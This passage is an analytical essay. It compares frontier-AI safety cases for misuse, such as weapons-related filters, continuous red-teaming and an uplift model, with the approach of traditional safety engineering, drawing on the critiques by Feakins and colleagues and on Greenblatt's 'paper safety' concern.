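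The criticism mostly targets a 2024 framework by Clymer and others and work that built on it, but much of it also applies to the misuse case. Safety engineers try to eliminate a hazard before they add protection against it. For a weapons filter, they would ask why the model can explain how to make a nerve agent, and whether the developer could have removed the relevant material from the training data. The misuse case starts from a dangerous model and covers only how well the safeguards contain it.

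Clymer and colleagues partly answer this in their appendix. They note that removing dangerous training data may not work because much of the knowledge has legitimate uses, and that researchers have shown that current methods of erasing knowledge after training are fragile. A developer who tried both might still need a filter. That is a good reason to keep the filter, but not to leave the earlier decisions out of the safety case. Evidence that the developer had removed some of the knowledge would also lower the estimated risk without safeguards, so the uplift model could include it.

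They also call a safety case "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification", and support this with continuous red-teaming. This red-teaming meets the engineers' demand for the period after release, but the period before release, when the developer chooses the data and the training method, remains largely uncovered.

Another objection is structural. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI safety case for attaching evidence directly to a claim without explaining how the evidence supports it. The misuse case does this repeatedly, listing only "expert assessment" under a claim, so a reader can't tell what the experts considered or where they disagreed. This would be fairly easy to fix in a real case, and the published one is only an outline.

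Feakins and colleagues discuss a more basic complaint from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers call this danger "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development, so it should encourage the work that Greenblatt wants. Their reply describes a well-run process, but a company still has an incentive to argue for its own product, which is why outside reviewers matter.

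The engineers' approach doesn't supply the missing numbers either. Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety argument for weapons-related output, with controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The sketch has placeholders where the evidence should go, such as an "X%" decrease in harmful outputs and "over X hours" of red-teaming before a jailbreak. It covers more of the system's life than the misuse case, but it has no equivalent of the uplift model for working out how large X needs to be. The two approaches could be combined by using the uplift model to set the required hours within a broader safety case.

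Feakins and colleagues also suggest that industry standards similar to SILs could help frontier AI, despite long-standing reservations about SILs. They see the levels that developers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use as a possible counterpart. Those levels describe dangerous capabilities that call for protection, so they are closer to a hazard assessment than to a SIL. A standard would still have to specify how reliable the protection at each level must be.
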